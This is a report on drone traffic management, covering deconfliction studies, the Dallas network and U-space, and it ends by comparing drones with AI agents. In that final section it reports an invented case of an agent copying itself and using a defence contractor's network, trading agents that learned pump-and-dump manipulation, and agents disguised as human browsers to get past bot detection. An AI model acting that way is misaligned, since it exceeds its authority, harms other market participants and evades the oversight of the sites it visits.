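Deconfliction removed more than 97% of the risk in every case here. With margins of 100 metres, raising the conformance requirement from 95% to 99% cut the remaining risk by about two thirds. With margins of 300 metres or more, a stricter requirement made no difference, because the blocks were already wide enough for the drones to meet it. Egorov and colleagues concluded that a regulator can't guarantee a level of safety by setting a conformance rate alone, because the size of the blocks also matters.

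In *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction* (2023), Evans, Egorov and colleagues added the share of operators that take part as a factor. They used a 25-kilometre square with flights spread evenly across it and a 5-kilometre square of Denver. In Denver, half the flights were deliveries from real warehouse locations, and others followed roads and railways or linked pairs of sites. Traffic ranged from 100 to 600 flights an hour.

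The team counted two drones as colliding when they came within 3 metres of each other horizontally. With deconfliction on, collisions were too rare to count reliably, so the team counted approaches within 42.5 metres and assumed that a fixed proportion of them would end in collision. In the simpler setting, that proportion was 17.6%, which came from runs without deconfliction. The estimate relies on a close approach being just as likely to become a collision when the drones have deconflicted plans, which may not be true.

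Collisions fell by about 99% in both settings when every operator took part and conformance was 95%. This matches the lower end of ASTM's estimate. The percentage reduction stayed roughly constant as traffic grew, although the number of collisions rose. Improving conformance from 95% to 99% made little difference in the simpler setting, and the team did not test 99% in Denver.

Participation mattered much more. When only 75% of flights took part, the safety benefit fell by 25% in the simpler setting and by 41% in Denver. Deconfliction in Denver then prevented about 58% of collisions instead of 99%, so roughly forty times as many still happened.

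Arithmetic explains most of the Denver result. Deconfliction fully protects a pair of drones only if both take part, and at 75% participation, both do in about 56% of pairs. The smaller loss in the other setting is harder to explain. Either way, a regulator working from these results should worry more about operators who don't take part than about raising members' conformance to their plans from 95% to 99%.

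That conclusion applies to errors in navigation and steering, which both studies modelled without weather or restricted airspace. They tested deconfliction before take-off, with no avoiding action during the flight. Their drones mostly wandered around their intended routes. A drone with a failing motor that drifts for a kilometre is a rarer and larger departure, and a conformance rate averaged over many flights could hide it almost completely.

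### When operators also need live warnings

Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, asked how rare such departures must be for operators to do without live monitoring. Their NASA model starts with p, the probability that a flight departs from its plan. It approximates the chance that a flight's blocks become invalid as p/2. For m flights in an hour, the chance that deconfliction still works for every pair is then:

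(1 − p/2)^(m(m − 1))

The model sets the collision risk to zero if deconfliction works for every pair. Otherwise, the risk is the same as without deconfliction, which in the main example is one collision in 10,000 flight hours. The target is one in 10 million.

With five flights in the hour, the formula allows no more than about one flight in 10,000 to leave its plan. With ten, it allows about one in 45,000. Above those rates, operators need live monitoring as well as planning before take-off to meet the target.

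These thresholds are rough. The formula treats every pair of flights as independent, so with ten flights it counts each flight's chance of straying nine times. Counting each flight once would relax the limit to about one in 5,000. Assuming that one stray drone removes the protection from all the others is also pessimistic. But the model is optimistic in assuming that live monitoring sends warnings instantly and that operators then resolve every conflict, which no real system could do. The numbers are less reliable than the general result, which is that as traffic grows, either departures have to become rarer or operators need warnings.

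Whether planning alone is enough also depends on how much harm a regulator will accept. Xue and colleagues measured harm by injuries on the ground and found that planning alone was enough in rural, suburban and urban areas at a limit of 1.5 injuries per 100,000 flight hours. With 10,000 drones in the air for 14 hours a day, that limit would permit 766 injuries a year.

### Monitoring over many flights

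A gust can push even a well-run drone off its plan, so a provider can judge whether an operator meets the 95% target only over many flights. Under rules that the FAA reproduces from the standard, the provider reviews the operator's recent record within a set number of days after each flight. The review covers a fixed number of days or a fixed number of flight hours, whichever includes more flights. If the operator misses the target, the provider sends it a notice with the period reviewed and the results.

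ASTM suggests that repeated failures may occur because the provider built the blocks incorrectly, someone misjudged how accurately the drone flies, or the operator's procedures are poor. The required notice goes to the operator, not to the regulator or the companies whose drones fly nearby. A provider that built the blocks incorrectly would therefore be reporting its own mistake to its customer.

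In its 2023 field test, the FAA found that aggregate monitoring was still a gap in companies' implementations of the standard. The gap is serious because ASTM relies on aggregate monitoring to verify that deconfliction provides the intended level of safety. Companies could exchange plans and remove overlaps without knowing how well the plans matched where their drones flew.

The FAA has since made aggregate monitoring part of its review of new providers. In the October 2024 version of its evaluation matrix, it asks them to explain how they detect persistent problems, find the causes and correct them. It also asks for a demonstration that operators meet the conformance requirements over a period of days and flight hours. The matrix's example of acceptable evidence for detecting persistent problems is a declaration by the provider. The matrix is guidance for applicants, so it doesn't show how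 well any operator has conformed.

One entry in the same document suggests that live monitoring was missing too. Under the standard, only a provider that offers live monitoring, which ASTM abbreviates as CMSA, may change a flight's state to nonconforming or contingent. The FAA's matrix marks that rule "N/A since no CMSA". If that note describes the American network as it stood in 2024, provider A could not have used the network to warn B about the drone over the river. The operator would have had to tell B another way, such as by phone.

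## How did federated traffic management fare in service?

Federated UTM now runs at commercial scale in the United States, where it supported about 500,000 flights in the first five months of 2026. Europe adopted fuller rules in 2021 but certified its first service provider only in 2025, and its first U-space airspace opened in January 2026. The American network's safety is harder to judge than its growth because most accounts come from the companies involved and the network leaves out crewed aircraft.

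### From trials to a working network

NASA tested UTM in four stages of increasing difficulty, beginning in 2015 with flights over open country and finishing in 2019 over the centres of Reno, Nevada, and Corpus Christi, Texas, where tall buildings can block radio and satellite signals. The FAA followed with a pilot programme, which ended in 2021, to support UTM within its own systems.

The last large rehearsal was the FAA's field test, which ran from July 2022 to April 2023 at sites in New York, Virginia and Texas. Six service providers, including Wing and ANRA, had to plan around one another's flights, make way for priority flights, respond to airspace closures and warn others when a drone left its plan. They completed software checks and two rounds of practice before a final demonstration. The FAA recorded how many attempts operators needed to get a plan accepted, how long they took to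 replan, and how quickly warnings reached other providers.

The FAA concluded that ASTM's standard should support deconfliction among several providers, and that automated tests were an effective way to check their software. It also found that companies had not fully implemented the standard's procedure for declaring a failed provider unavailable, and that they still had to agree on the quality of service they owed one another. The FAA thought that only real operations could advance UTM further.

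That was a sensible conclusion. A field test can show that messages arrive and that different companies' software produces the same answer, but not how rivals behave when waiting for another company's drone delays a customer's order.

### The first year around Dallas

In 2023, drone companies asked the FAA to let them use UTM in daily operations. According to *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a paper the US government submitted to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, the FAA then worked with them on an evaluation that started in North Texas, where several companies already flew or expected to.

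As a first step, the companies would use strategic deconfliction only to stop drones from hitting other drones. A provider whose service passed the FAA's review would receive a letter of acceptance, and operators could then cite that service when they asked permission to fly BVLOS.

Butterworth-Hayes lists these milestones from the first year:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June 2024 | Manna and Wing make the first operational flights in shared airspace, with ANRA as a service provider |
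| July 2024 | FAA accepts the services of Wing and Zipline |
| November 2024 | FAA has accepted the services of DroneUp and ANRA |
| December 2024 | FAA adds ANRA's service to the flight authorisation of the Arlington police |
| May 2025 | Commercial flights by Flytrex and Wing begin to overlap regularly |
| June 2025 | Network has 13 participants, four letters of acceptance and operations in five states |

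The US government's paper differs slightly, dating the letters for DroneUp and ANRA to October and counting 12 service providers in June 2025. By either account, about two thirds of the members were still waiting for a letter.

Butterworth-Hayes reports no major safety incidents in that first year. This is limited evidence of safety, because the network had little traffic to manage for most of the year. Commercial flights began to overlap regularly only in May 2025, 11 months after the first shared flights.

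Most of the problems he found were administrative, such as the 90-day wait for rule changes and newcomers missing the 60-day deadline to join. The outages that blocked other companies' new flights were more serious. They happened during the qualification period, when some providers fell short of the performance they had promised the other members. Qualification is partly meant to find such faults, but the FAA's field test had already exposed the gap in how companies handled a failed provider.

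Two committees run the network, one for operations and one for technology. Every provider that has signed the agreement has a representative on them, the FAA and NASA send observers, and the committees can invite operators who use the services. Pilots of crewed aircraft and residents under the flight paths have no seats of their own. The providers therefore write most of the rules for sharing airspace among themselves, although the FAA can refuse to accept a service.

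The companies involved also supply most of the evidence. Butterworth-Hayes bases much of his account on interviews with Wing, Zipline, Manna, DroneUp and ANRA, and he attributes the statement that outages were rare to industry stakeholders. Babiarz and colleagues, who declared that the system works well, are not independent either. The FAA's account is more official, but the agency designed the evaluation and has its own reasons to want it to succeed.

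### Traffic in 2026

The best figures for two companies sharing airspace come from a press release by Flytrex, a food delivery company, titled *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (sUAS News, 2026). In January and February 2026, Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace at Little Elm and Wylie, near Dallas. At Wylie, Wing's base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. The two companies flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, usually for more than ten hours a day, and their combined daily flights more than tripled between January and February.

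Flytrex reports that the system removed every conflict between flight plans and that there were "zero airspace conflicts". Its product manager, quoted in the release, also co-chairs the network's technical committee. The claim is plausible, but it mainly concerns plans, and the discovery service's version check should already prevent nearly all overlaps between them. Flytrex doesn't say how often its drones strayed from their plans or how close they came to Wing's.

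CANSO's *Scaling up drone operations* reports 500,000 flights nationwide in five months. CANSO is a trade association for air traffic control organisations, and its article draws on an interview with Reinaldo Negron, who leads Wing's work on UTM. The article puts the network at about 15 companies and 5,000 flights a day. Flytrex counted 17 providers and operators in January.

Negron also told CANSO that 100,000 overlapping flights were taking place each month. This figure needs some caution because half a million flights in five months is exactly 100,000 a month, so it would mean that every flight supported by UTM overlapped with another company's. Flytrex's headline figure for its overlapping flights with other operators was just under 10,000 a month. Negron may have been counting every flight in areas where more than one company operates, whether or not another drone was nearby.

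By any of these counts, traffic is growing fast, but it is still light compared with what researchers have simulated. Flytrex and Wing together averaged about 260 flights a day across their two sites, or roughly 13 an hour at each site over a ten-hour day. Evans and colleagues simulated at least 100 flights an hour over part of Denver.

### How much the safety record can show

Collisions between drones should be rare even without coordination, so a short record with none of them is weak evidence that coordination works.

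If an average delivery flight lasts ten minutes, the 8,000 deliveries near Dallas amount to about 1,300 flight hours. NASA's conformance model uses an assumed rate of one collision per 10,000 flight hours without deconfliction. At that rate, Flytrex and Wing would have had about a seven in eight chance of avoiding a collision in January and February even if they had ignored each other completely.

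The network would need about 30 million flight hours without a collision to show with 95% confidence that it meets that model's target of one collision in 10 million hours. At its pace in early 2026, and with the same ten-minute flights, that would take about 150 years.

The case for strategic deconfliction therefore still rests mainly on simulations and on the logic of keeping flights apart. Providers could test it much sooner by counting more frequent events, such as close approaches and deviations from plans. The FAA can request the data needed for this, but the companies have published little of it.

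Live conformance monitoring was also still missing. In September 2025, the US government's paper to ICAO listed it among the services the FAA wanted to add, along with priority levels and ways for organisations to run the discovery service jointly. The American results so far cover planning before take-off, and there is little automatic help once a flight has gone wrong.

### Crewed aircraft outside the network

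Helicopters and small planes are outside the network, so each drone operator needs its own way to detect and avoid them. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (February 2026) examines how well operators can do this. The auditors visited the North Texas site and interviewed about two dozen companies, pilots' groups, researchers and public bodies, but this sample can't represent the whole field.

By December 2025, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for drone flights beyond visual line of sight. Most rely on ADS-B. The drone or its operator receives a crewed aircraft's ADS-B signal, sometimes from a few miles away, and moves the drone out of the way. Drone companies told GAO that this was the most effective method available.

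A drone that relies on broadcasts to detect other aircraft will miss any that aren't broadcasting. Gliders and balloons without electrical systems can't carry standard broadcast equipment. Crop dusters and some helicopters don't have to carry it if they stay at low altitude outside the airspace where the FAA requires it. Police and military aircraft may switch it off on sensitive missions, and hills can block the signal. As a result, a drone often can't receive signals from the crewed aircraft most likely to share its altitude.

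Other sensors can detect aircraft that don't broadcast, but each has drawbacks. Cameras may confuse planes with birds, microphones pick up wind and road traffic, and ground radar may have a short range and is hard to move. Pilots' groups told GAO that the safest arrangement was ADS-B plus one of these sensors. One drone company objected that extra sensors make a drone heavier, so it does more damage if it hits something. Both points are reasonable, though the objection is weaker for sensors on the ground.

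More pilots could also choose to broadcast. Some refuse because they fear the FAA or the police would use the data against them, for example to enforce noise rules. The FAA wrote a standard for a simpler beacon that exempt aircraft could carry, but no manufacturer has produced one, partly because of the cost. In 2024, the agency tested portable ADS-B transmitters and found that the device's position in the cockpit, its orientation and the aircraft's structure all weakened the signal, and that the losses could multiply.

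The FAA's long-term goal is an airspace where every aircraft shares its position electronically, with the first systems working by about 2035. GAO found that the agency had no detailed plan for including drones. The FAA's roadmap showed work on detecting and avoiding aircraft continuing until 2030, but no milestones after 2026. FAA officials said they had limited resources and had put them into the BVLOS rule and waivers. GAO recommended that the FAA set out roles, costs and technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

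This limits how far the Dallas results apply elsewhere. Babiarz and colleagues argue that North Texas could be copied in areas with similar airspace, such as the zones around major airports where crewed aircraft generally have to broadcast their position. They call the visibility of private aircraft "the elephant in the room". In open country with crop dusters and gliders, two delivery companies could coordinate perfectly with each other and still fail to detect the aircraft they most need to avoid.

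### Planning ahead or avoiding in flight

It is also unclear how much any low-altitude system should depend on plans when helicopters share the airspace. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reported that Wing and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter differed over strategic deconfliction, which relies on flight plans, and dynamic deconfliction, which adjusts flights in the air.

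Planning ahead suits a delivery drone, which has a known destination and usually a route that software chose. It can also wait on the ground for a minute with almost no effect on the delivery. A helicopter pilot looking for a missing person doesn't know the route in advance, and reserving enough airspace for the whole search would keep everyone else out of the area.

Avoiding conflicts in flight suits the helicopter better, but it requires each aircraft to know where the other is, which is the problem GAO described. It also leaves far less time to react.

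The FAA's design allows for both. Commercial UAV News describes one layer for planning before flight and an operational layer for changes in the air, on the assumption that relatively few flights will need to depart from their plans. That assumption fits parcel deliveries much better than police or rescue flights. As more emergency services fly drones, more flights will rely on the operational layer, which is the less developed of the two.

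### From letters to certificates

The FAA's proposed BVLOS rule, Part 108, would make much of this permanent. A companion rule, Part 146, would replace letters of acceptance with certificates for companies that the FAA calls automated data service providers. To qualify, a company would have to show that its service meets a standard the FAA has accepted, such as one written by an industry body.

A letter and a certificate may involve similar evidence, but the letter only supports an operator's application for its own waiver or exemption. A certificate would give the provider a legal status and duties that the FAA could enforce, including the data security requirements that Card described.

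According to CANSO, Part 108 would also require drones to use strategic deconfliction over populated areas. This could matter more for safety than the certificates, because lower participation sharply reduced the benefit of deconfliction in simulations by Evans and colleagues. The network now has about 15 to 17 members, while the FAA has approved more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers. Some waiver holders buy services from members, and others fly where there is no other traffic, but many are probably outside the network.

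According to GAO, the FAA said in the proposal that it had learned from North Texas that industry can effectively govern many aspects of a UTM system by itself. The North Texas experience supports this for a small group of companies that all wanted the FAA's approval. It doesn't show how well they would govern themselves if one had a strong reason to break the rules, or if the incumbents wanted to keep a competitor out.

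Small commercial drones must now give way to all other aircraft. The most disputed part of the proposed Part 108 rules would reverse this in some places, requiring crewed aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position to give way to drones. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, for controlled airspace around busier airports and for the most densely populated areas. The FAA plans to allow a cheap portable transmitter that would let pilots keep their right of way.

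AOPA, a pilots' association, says the proposal drew more than a million comments. It opposes the change, as do groups representing helicopter and fixed-wing pilots. A practical difficulty is that pilots can't give way to a small drone they can't see, and those without electronic equipment are the least likely to know it is there. The FAA had raised a similar concern about an advisory committee's earlier version, telling GAO that aircraft without ADS-B, and those flying sensitive missions with it switched off, might not be able to give way. In January 2026, the agency reopened the comment period to seek more views on right of way and on equipment that makes aircraft electronically visible.

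The timetable has slipped as well. Congress wanted a proposed rule by September 2024, but the FAA published it almost 11 months late, on 7 August 2025. The law allows 16 months from publication for the final rule, so the deadline is 7 December 2026. On 3 December, the rule was still under White House review.

### Europe wrote the rules first

The European Union took the opposite order. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) set out a complete system before any country had a commercial network. It applies only in areas that a member state designates as U-space airspace, after assessing the risks there. Inside those areas, most drones may fly only with the support of four services:

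- **Network identification** gives authorised users the drone's identity and position, the pilot's position and the operator's registration number throughout the flight.
- **Geo-awareness** tells operators about restrictions and closures.
- **Flight authorisation** checks each flight against others and sets how far the drone may deviate from its plan.
- **Traffic information** warns operators about other drones and crewed aircraft nearby.

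A member state can also require weather information and conformance monitoring. If it requires conformance monitoring, a provider that detects a deviation must alert the operator, nearby operators, other providers in the same airspace and the relevant air traffic controllers. The recipients must acknowledge the alert.

Only a certified company may provide these services. An operator may serve itself, as Wing does in the United States, but the law then treats it as a provider, so it also needs a certificate. National authorities certify providers, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies those that offer pan-European services.

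| | American network | U-space |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Areas where members choose to coordinate | Areas that a member state designates |
| Approval of providers | Letter of acceptance for strategic deconfliction | Certificate |
| Before each flight | Provider registers a plan that avoids others | Provider authorises the flight |
| Identification over a network | Not required | Mandatory |
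| Live conformance monitoring | Planned as of September 2025 | Required if the member state chooses |
| Crewed aircraft | Outside the network | Must be electronically visible |

The last row shows U-space's main advantage. EASA's *What is a U-space airspace?* explains that crewed aircraft flying in U-space need a device that makes them electronically visible to drone operators and service providers. In controlled airspace, air traffic services can also temporarily change the boundaries of a U-space area to keep drones apart from crewed aircraft under their control. As written, these rules would address much of what GAO found missing in the United States.

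U-space is more centralised in that each airspace needs a common source of information about its boundaries, restrictions and certified providers, and a member state may appoint a single organisation to supply it. Spain has chosen its air traffic control company, ENAIRE, which will have the exclusive role once certified. Companies can still compete to plan and authorise flights. CANSO explains that the common information provider can't also be a service provider, because that would effectively create a national monopoly.

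Some countries outside Europe are buying a national platform from a single supplier instead. CANSO reports that Singapore has awarded a contract to Thales and that Malaysia is working with Unifly.

### Why U-space has been slow

EASA certified its first U-space service provider, ANRA, in May 2025, four years after the regulation was adopted and more than two years after it took effect. AIN's *EASA Certifies First U-space Service Provider* (2025) reports that the agency spent two years testing and evaluating the company's operations.

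On 1 January 2026, Italy opened what its aviation authority calls Europe's first operational U-space, at San Salvo on the Adriatic coast. The airspace is for experimental and emergency flights, according to Aviontourism's *ENAC launches the first European U-Space* (2025). Amazon had launched a drone delivery project in San Salvo but abandoned it and gave up its Italian operator's certificate before the airspace opened.

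Very few U-space airspaces are in operation, though the exact number is uncertain. Autonomy Global's *From Rules to Runways* reports that member states had designated only a few. CANSO's article, which includes traffic figures up to May 2026, says Europe had none. The opening of San Salvo contradicts this, unless CANSO means airspace with regular commercial traffic.

In Spain, ENAIRE recorded 7,570 drone operations that needed advance coordination in 2025. CANSO estimates that the American network handles that many flights in less than two days. The Spanish total understates drone activity because it excludes flights that didn't need coordination, but it suggests that few places in Spain yet have enough traffic to need competing service providers.

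People in the industry give several reasons for the delay. Autonomy Global reports that many governments are still unsure how to define a U-space area. Amit Ganjoo of ANRA told Butterworth-Hayes that Europe's stricter certification requirements would probably mean fewer providers. Negron blames a top-down approach. He told CANSO that Europe has all the ingredients but hasn't "found the right recipe yet". Both men work for companies that have done well under the American system, and ANRA, as the first certified provider, could also gain from having few European competitors.

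The design may also have left governments, service providers and delivery companies waiting for one another. Governments have little reason to designate airspace that no certified provider can serve, and companies have little reason to spend two years on certification if they have nowhere to sell their service. Delivery companies can't plan a business around airspace or services that don't yet exist. San Salvo overcame this problem only after its best-known prospective customer had left.

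A proposal called U-Space Light would let operators use automated maps to reduce risk while full networks develop. It would bring Europe closer to the American method of starting with a limited service where there is demand.

### Approval case by case or certification first?

The American approach has produced far more flights, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulation. The United States already had several well-funded delivery companies that wanted to fly over the same suburbs. Europe might have had little traffic in 2026 even if it had issued letters like the FAA's.

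ANRA is a closer comparison because it went through both processes. The American group began work in the summer of 2023, and ANRA received its letter about 15 months later, in October or November 2024. EASA's evaluation took two years, but the American letter covers one service, while a U-space provider is responsible for at least four. For the amount of work involved, European certification doesn't look especially slow. The shortage of designated airspace seems to have held U-space back more.

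A stronger argument for approving services case by case is that regulators can learn from them before setting the rules. When daily use exposed a problem, the Americans could change their network's rules in 90 days. Europe has amended its regulation only once since 2021. The European regulation also settles questions that the Americans are still working out. For example, it requires flights of equal priority to be ordered first come, first served, so the Commission might have to amend it if a lottery or smaller reservations proved fairer.

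Case-by-case approval has drawbacks that the traffic figures don't show. The FAA has had to review hundreds of waivers, and companies can't be sure that the next one will be approved. Coverage depends on who chooses to join, and the public learns about safety mainly from companies with a stake in the findings. Certification should help with all of these problems, but only if it comes with a duty to take part and report results.

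It seems better to approve one well-defined service, let companies use it in real traffic, and then write general rules, as the Americans have done, perhaps partly by accident. But temporary arrangements can then last for years, as the late BVLOS rule shows. Europe was right to deal with crewed aircraft from the start, which the Americans put off.

The American method also depended on the FAA's power to refuse permission for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. That power gave companies a strong commercial reason to join the network, pass the tests and share their plans with competitors. Without it, the letters of acceptance would have mattered much less, and the companies might never have agreed to cooperate.

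## Which differences between drones and AI agents matter?

The FAA can refuse permission for drone flights beyond visual line of sight, but no authority has that power over AI agents everywhere they act. Other mechanisms for managing drones depend on facts that are easier to overlook, such as that a drone is a single object and eventually has to land.

Agents don't meet several of these conditions, which makes them harder to manage than drones, but they are easier to manage in a few ways. Hardly anyone has compared the two directly, so arguments without a named source are inferences from how the drone systems work.

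### One drone, many copies

A drone keeps its serial number until it crashes or someone scraps it. Remote ID and any record of how well a drone has flown both rely on this.

It is less clear what an AI agent's identifier should refer to than what a drone's should. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four possibilities: the trained model, the agent as someone has configured it, one running copy of that agent, and the authority that a person or company has delegated to it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each instance, which for a chatbot is roughly one user's conversation. Under its definition, asking the chatbot to regenerate a response creates a new instance.

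*How to Count AIs* illustrates the problem with an invented case. A man lets an agent speed up his home internet, and the agent makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

In their paper, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties an agent's action to a person or company. "Thick" identification picks out the agent itself, as a lasting entity with consistent goals, so that the law can penalise it directly. They argue that society needs both, because even a careful owner can't foresee or watch every decision an agent makes.

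Drone regulators have never tried to penalise a drone itself, so their experience applies only to thin identification, which links an agent to the person it works for. Copying an agent does less damage to this kind of identification, because ten copies working for the same person should all lead back to that person.

Copying and updating are a bigger problem for records of conduct. Aggregate conformance monitoring is useful for drones because next week's flights will probably involve the same drones and procedures. An agent's developer can replace its model overnight, and its user can rewrite its instructions in a minute. After either change, a good record is a poor guide to how the agent will behave. Otsuka and colleagues point out that even an unchanged agent may respond differently to the same input. They conclude that current credentials can show which agent is calling but not what it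 will do next.

Signatures suit agents better than drones in one respect. An officer still has to match a signed Remote ID message to a drone by eye, whereas an agent's request to a website is itself the action, so a signature on the request identifies whoever took that action. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 prominent agents and found that one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. However, a signature cannot distinguish between two copies of an agent that use the same key.

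### Conflicts without a shared location

Two drones can collide only if they are in the same place at the same time, so a few coordinates and times are enough to find every potential collision between declared flights. The location also shows which providers need to exchange plans, and whom to warn if a drone strays.

Two agents may want the same airline seat or try to change the same file, much as two drones may need the same airspace. These conflicts are easier to prevent than drone collisions because the seat or file has an owner whose software can reject the second request. An airline, for example, can avoid selling a seat twice without using a discovery service.

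Other conflicts involve no shared resource that anyone could have listed in advance. Suppose one of a woman's agents books her a flight on Tuesday, while another accepts a meeting at her office that day. She cannot do both, but each booking is valid and the agents used separate systems, so neither the airline nor her employer can see the conflict.

In markets, the fact that agents are using the same resource may not show whether any of them is causing harm. *How to Count AIs* cites research in which agents trained to trade shares developed pump-and-dump strategies without being asked to, driving up a price so that they could sell at the top. Such an agent trades the same shares as its victims, but so does everyone else in that market. A register of planned trades would therefore be full of harmless overlaps, and someone would still have to work out which combinations of trades were manipulative.

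Strategic deconfliction should therefore carry over to bookings, files and records much better than to markets or to one person's conflicting plans.

### One regulator and many owners

The FAA's Remote ID rule covers recreational and commercial flights throughout US airspace, but an agent arranging a holiday may deal with an airline, a hotel and a bank within a few minutes, each with its own terms. According to Otsuka and colleagues, a service that receives an agent from another organisation usually has no prior reason to trust whoever issued its credentials, and no agreed way to interpret the permissions they contain.

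National rules also differ. When Otsuka and colleagues compared five jurisdictions in April 2026, the European Union had scheduled disclosure duties for August, China already required labels on AI-generated content, and the United States had no federal law on AI identity. Japan relied on principles without penalties, while Singapore's cybersecurity guidance called for registries of trusted agents. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that satisfies the European rules might break the Chinese ones. A developer could presumably avoid this conflict by adding both kinds of label, but would still have to satisfy regulators who are trying to solve different problems.

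It will be harder to make agents take part in a common system than it was for drones, because so many owners and governments are involved. An international standard may still be possible, like ASTM's for drones. Chan, Kolt and colleagues offer a more encouraging example in HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic and lets browsers verify which site they have reached. HTTPS became normal without central enforcement, largely because browser makers, search companies and other organisations pressed for it.

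However, a website that adopted HTTPS gained its visitors' trust, whereas an agent that identifies itself may gain nothing or may lose access to the website it is visiting.

### Refusing entry

An unidentified drone can take off. The main exception is a newer drone that must ground itself if its built-in Remote ID fails. Pilot Institute's *Remote ID Rules for Home-Built FPV Drones* notes that home-built drones are exempt from that requirement, and many older drones have no Remote ID. Officials can only try to find the operators of these drones during or after the flight.

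A website or payment system can check an agent before it acts. For example, an airline could accept bookings only from people and identified agents, and refuse to sell a ticket to any unidentified agent it recognised as an agent. Software could repeat this check at every purchase, without the nearby police officer and receiver needed to check a drone. The airline also controls something the agent's user wants, whereas a drone operator can use the air without anyone's cooperation.

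These are good reasons to expect higher compliance online than the FAA achieved. They are strongest for services that already identify their users. A bank has to verify its customers, so it can usually trace an agent's payment to an account holder even if the agent has no identifier of its own.

Services can admit unidentified agents but limit how quickly they make requests, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest. A service could also let identified agents skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Owners of older drones had no such incentive to buy a Remote ID module, which only let them keep flying where they had flown before.

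### Agents that pass for people

A website can refuse unidentified agents only if it can recognise them. An officer can see that a drone overhead isn't a person, but a website receives much the same clicks and requests from AI agents as from people.

Many developers make recognition harder. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents published stable identifying details that a website could check. Six of the 30 were set up to look like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. One product, Browser Use, advertised that it could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

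Earlier research cited in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular websites actively blocked AI bots. The paper proposes identifying agents from patterns in their behaviour and network traffic, which would let websites detect agents much as radar detects aircraft. Developers could respond by making their agents behave more like humans.

If a website can't tell agents from people but still wants to exclude unidentified agents, it has to ask everyone for identification. That may be acceptable at a bank. On a news site or a discussion forum, it would end anonymous reading for millions of people, which is a lot to give up to keep out some bots.

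### When the gatekeeper is a competitor

Gatekeepers may also use identification to shut out rivals. This is at issue in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and limit them to the public parts of its site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products. Perplexity then declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

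Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 a district court barred Perplexity's assistant from customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted that ban on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" in a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

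Perplexity had told the court that the ban aimed to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best product or price for a customer, which the judges found weak, and that it created security risks, which they found unconvincing. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" and reports that Amazon lost a further attempt to block the assistant in September.

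The ruling came at a preliminary stage and covers only the anti-hacking laws. Cooley notes that the result might differ for a more autonomous agent or one whose developer contacts the website directly. The court left Amazon free to set terms for its own customers.

Eric Goldman, who published McCarthy's article with his own comments, sees no easy answer. If the law enforced every restriction a website announced, people could break the law by visiting sites without checking the terms. Yet Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and website owners need some legal power to stop hostile traffic, though Goldman expects them to claim more than they need.

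The FAA has no delivery business, so it gains nothing commercially by grounding an identified drone, but a shop may gain a great deal by turning away another company's shopping agent. If identifying agents mainly gets them excluded, developers will disguise them instead. Whether refusing entry online works better than enforcement in the air therefore depends partly on whether gatekeepers treat identified agents fairly.

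### Open-weight models and home-built drones

Remote ID relies heavily on manufacturers. By most accounts, a few companies led by China's DJI have sold most of the small drones in use, so rules for manufacturers affect many owners at once.

AI models look similarly concentrated. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The index covers only prominent products, so it probably overstates the concentration among agents as a whole.

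A model company also has less control over identification than a drone maker, which controls the whole device, including its transmitter. OpenAI has similar control over ChatGPT Agent because it supplies both the model and the agent. But when another company builds an agent on OpenAI's model, that company's software usually contacts the websites. OpenAI could make identification a condition of using its model, but it might be unable to check whether the agent complied.

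NASA's conformance model assumes that drones stray independently, but agents that share an AI model might all misread a web page in the same way and fail together. Staufer and colleagues warn that an outage or a decline in safety at one model company could affect many agents at once.

Once a developer publishes the trained parameters of an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and none of these companies controls it. The nearest equivalent is a home-built drone, which the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile define as one an individual built solely for education or recreation. The FAA exempts these drones from its production rules, which leaves compliance to their owners.

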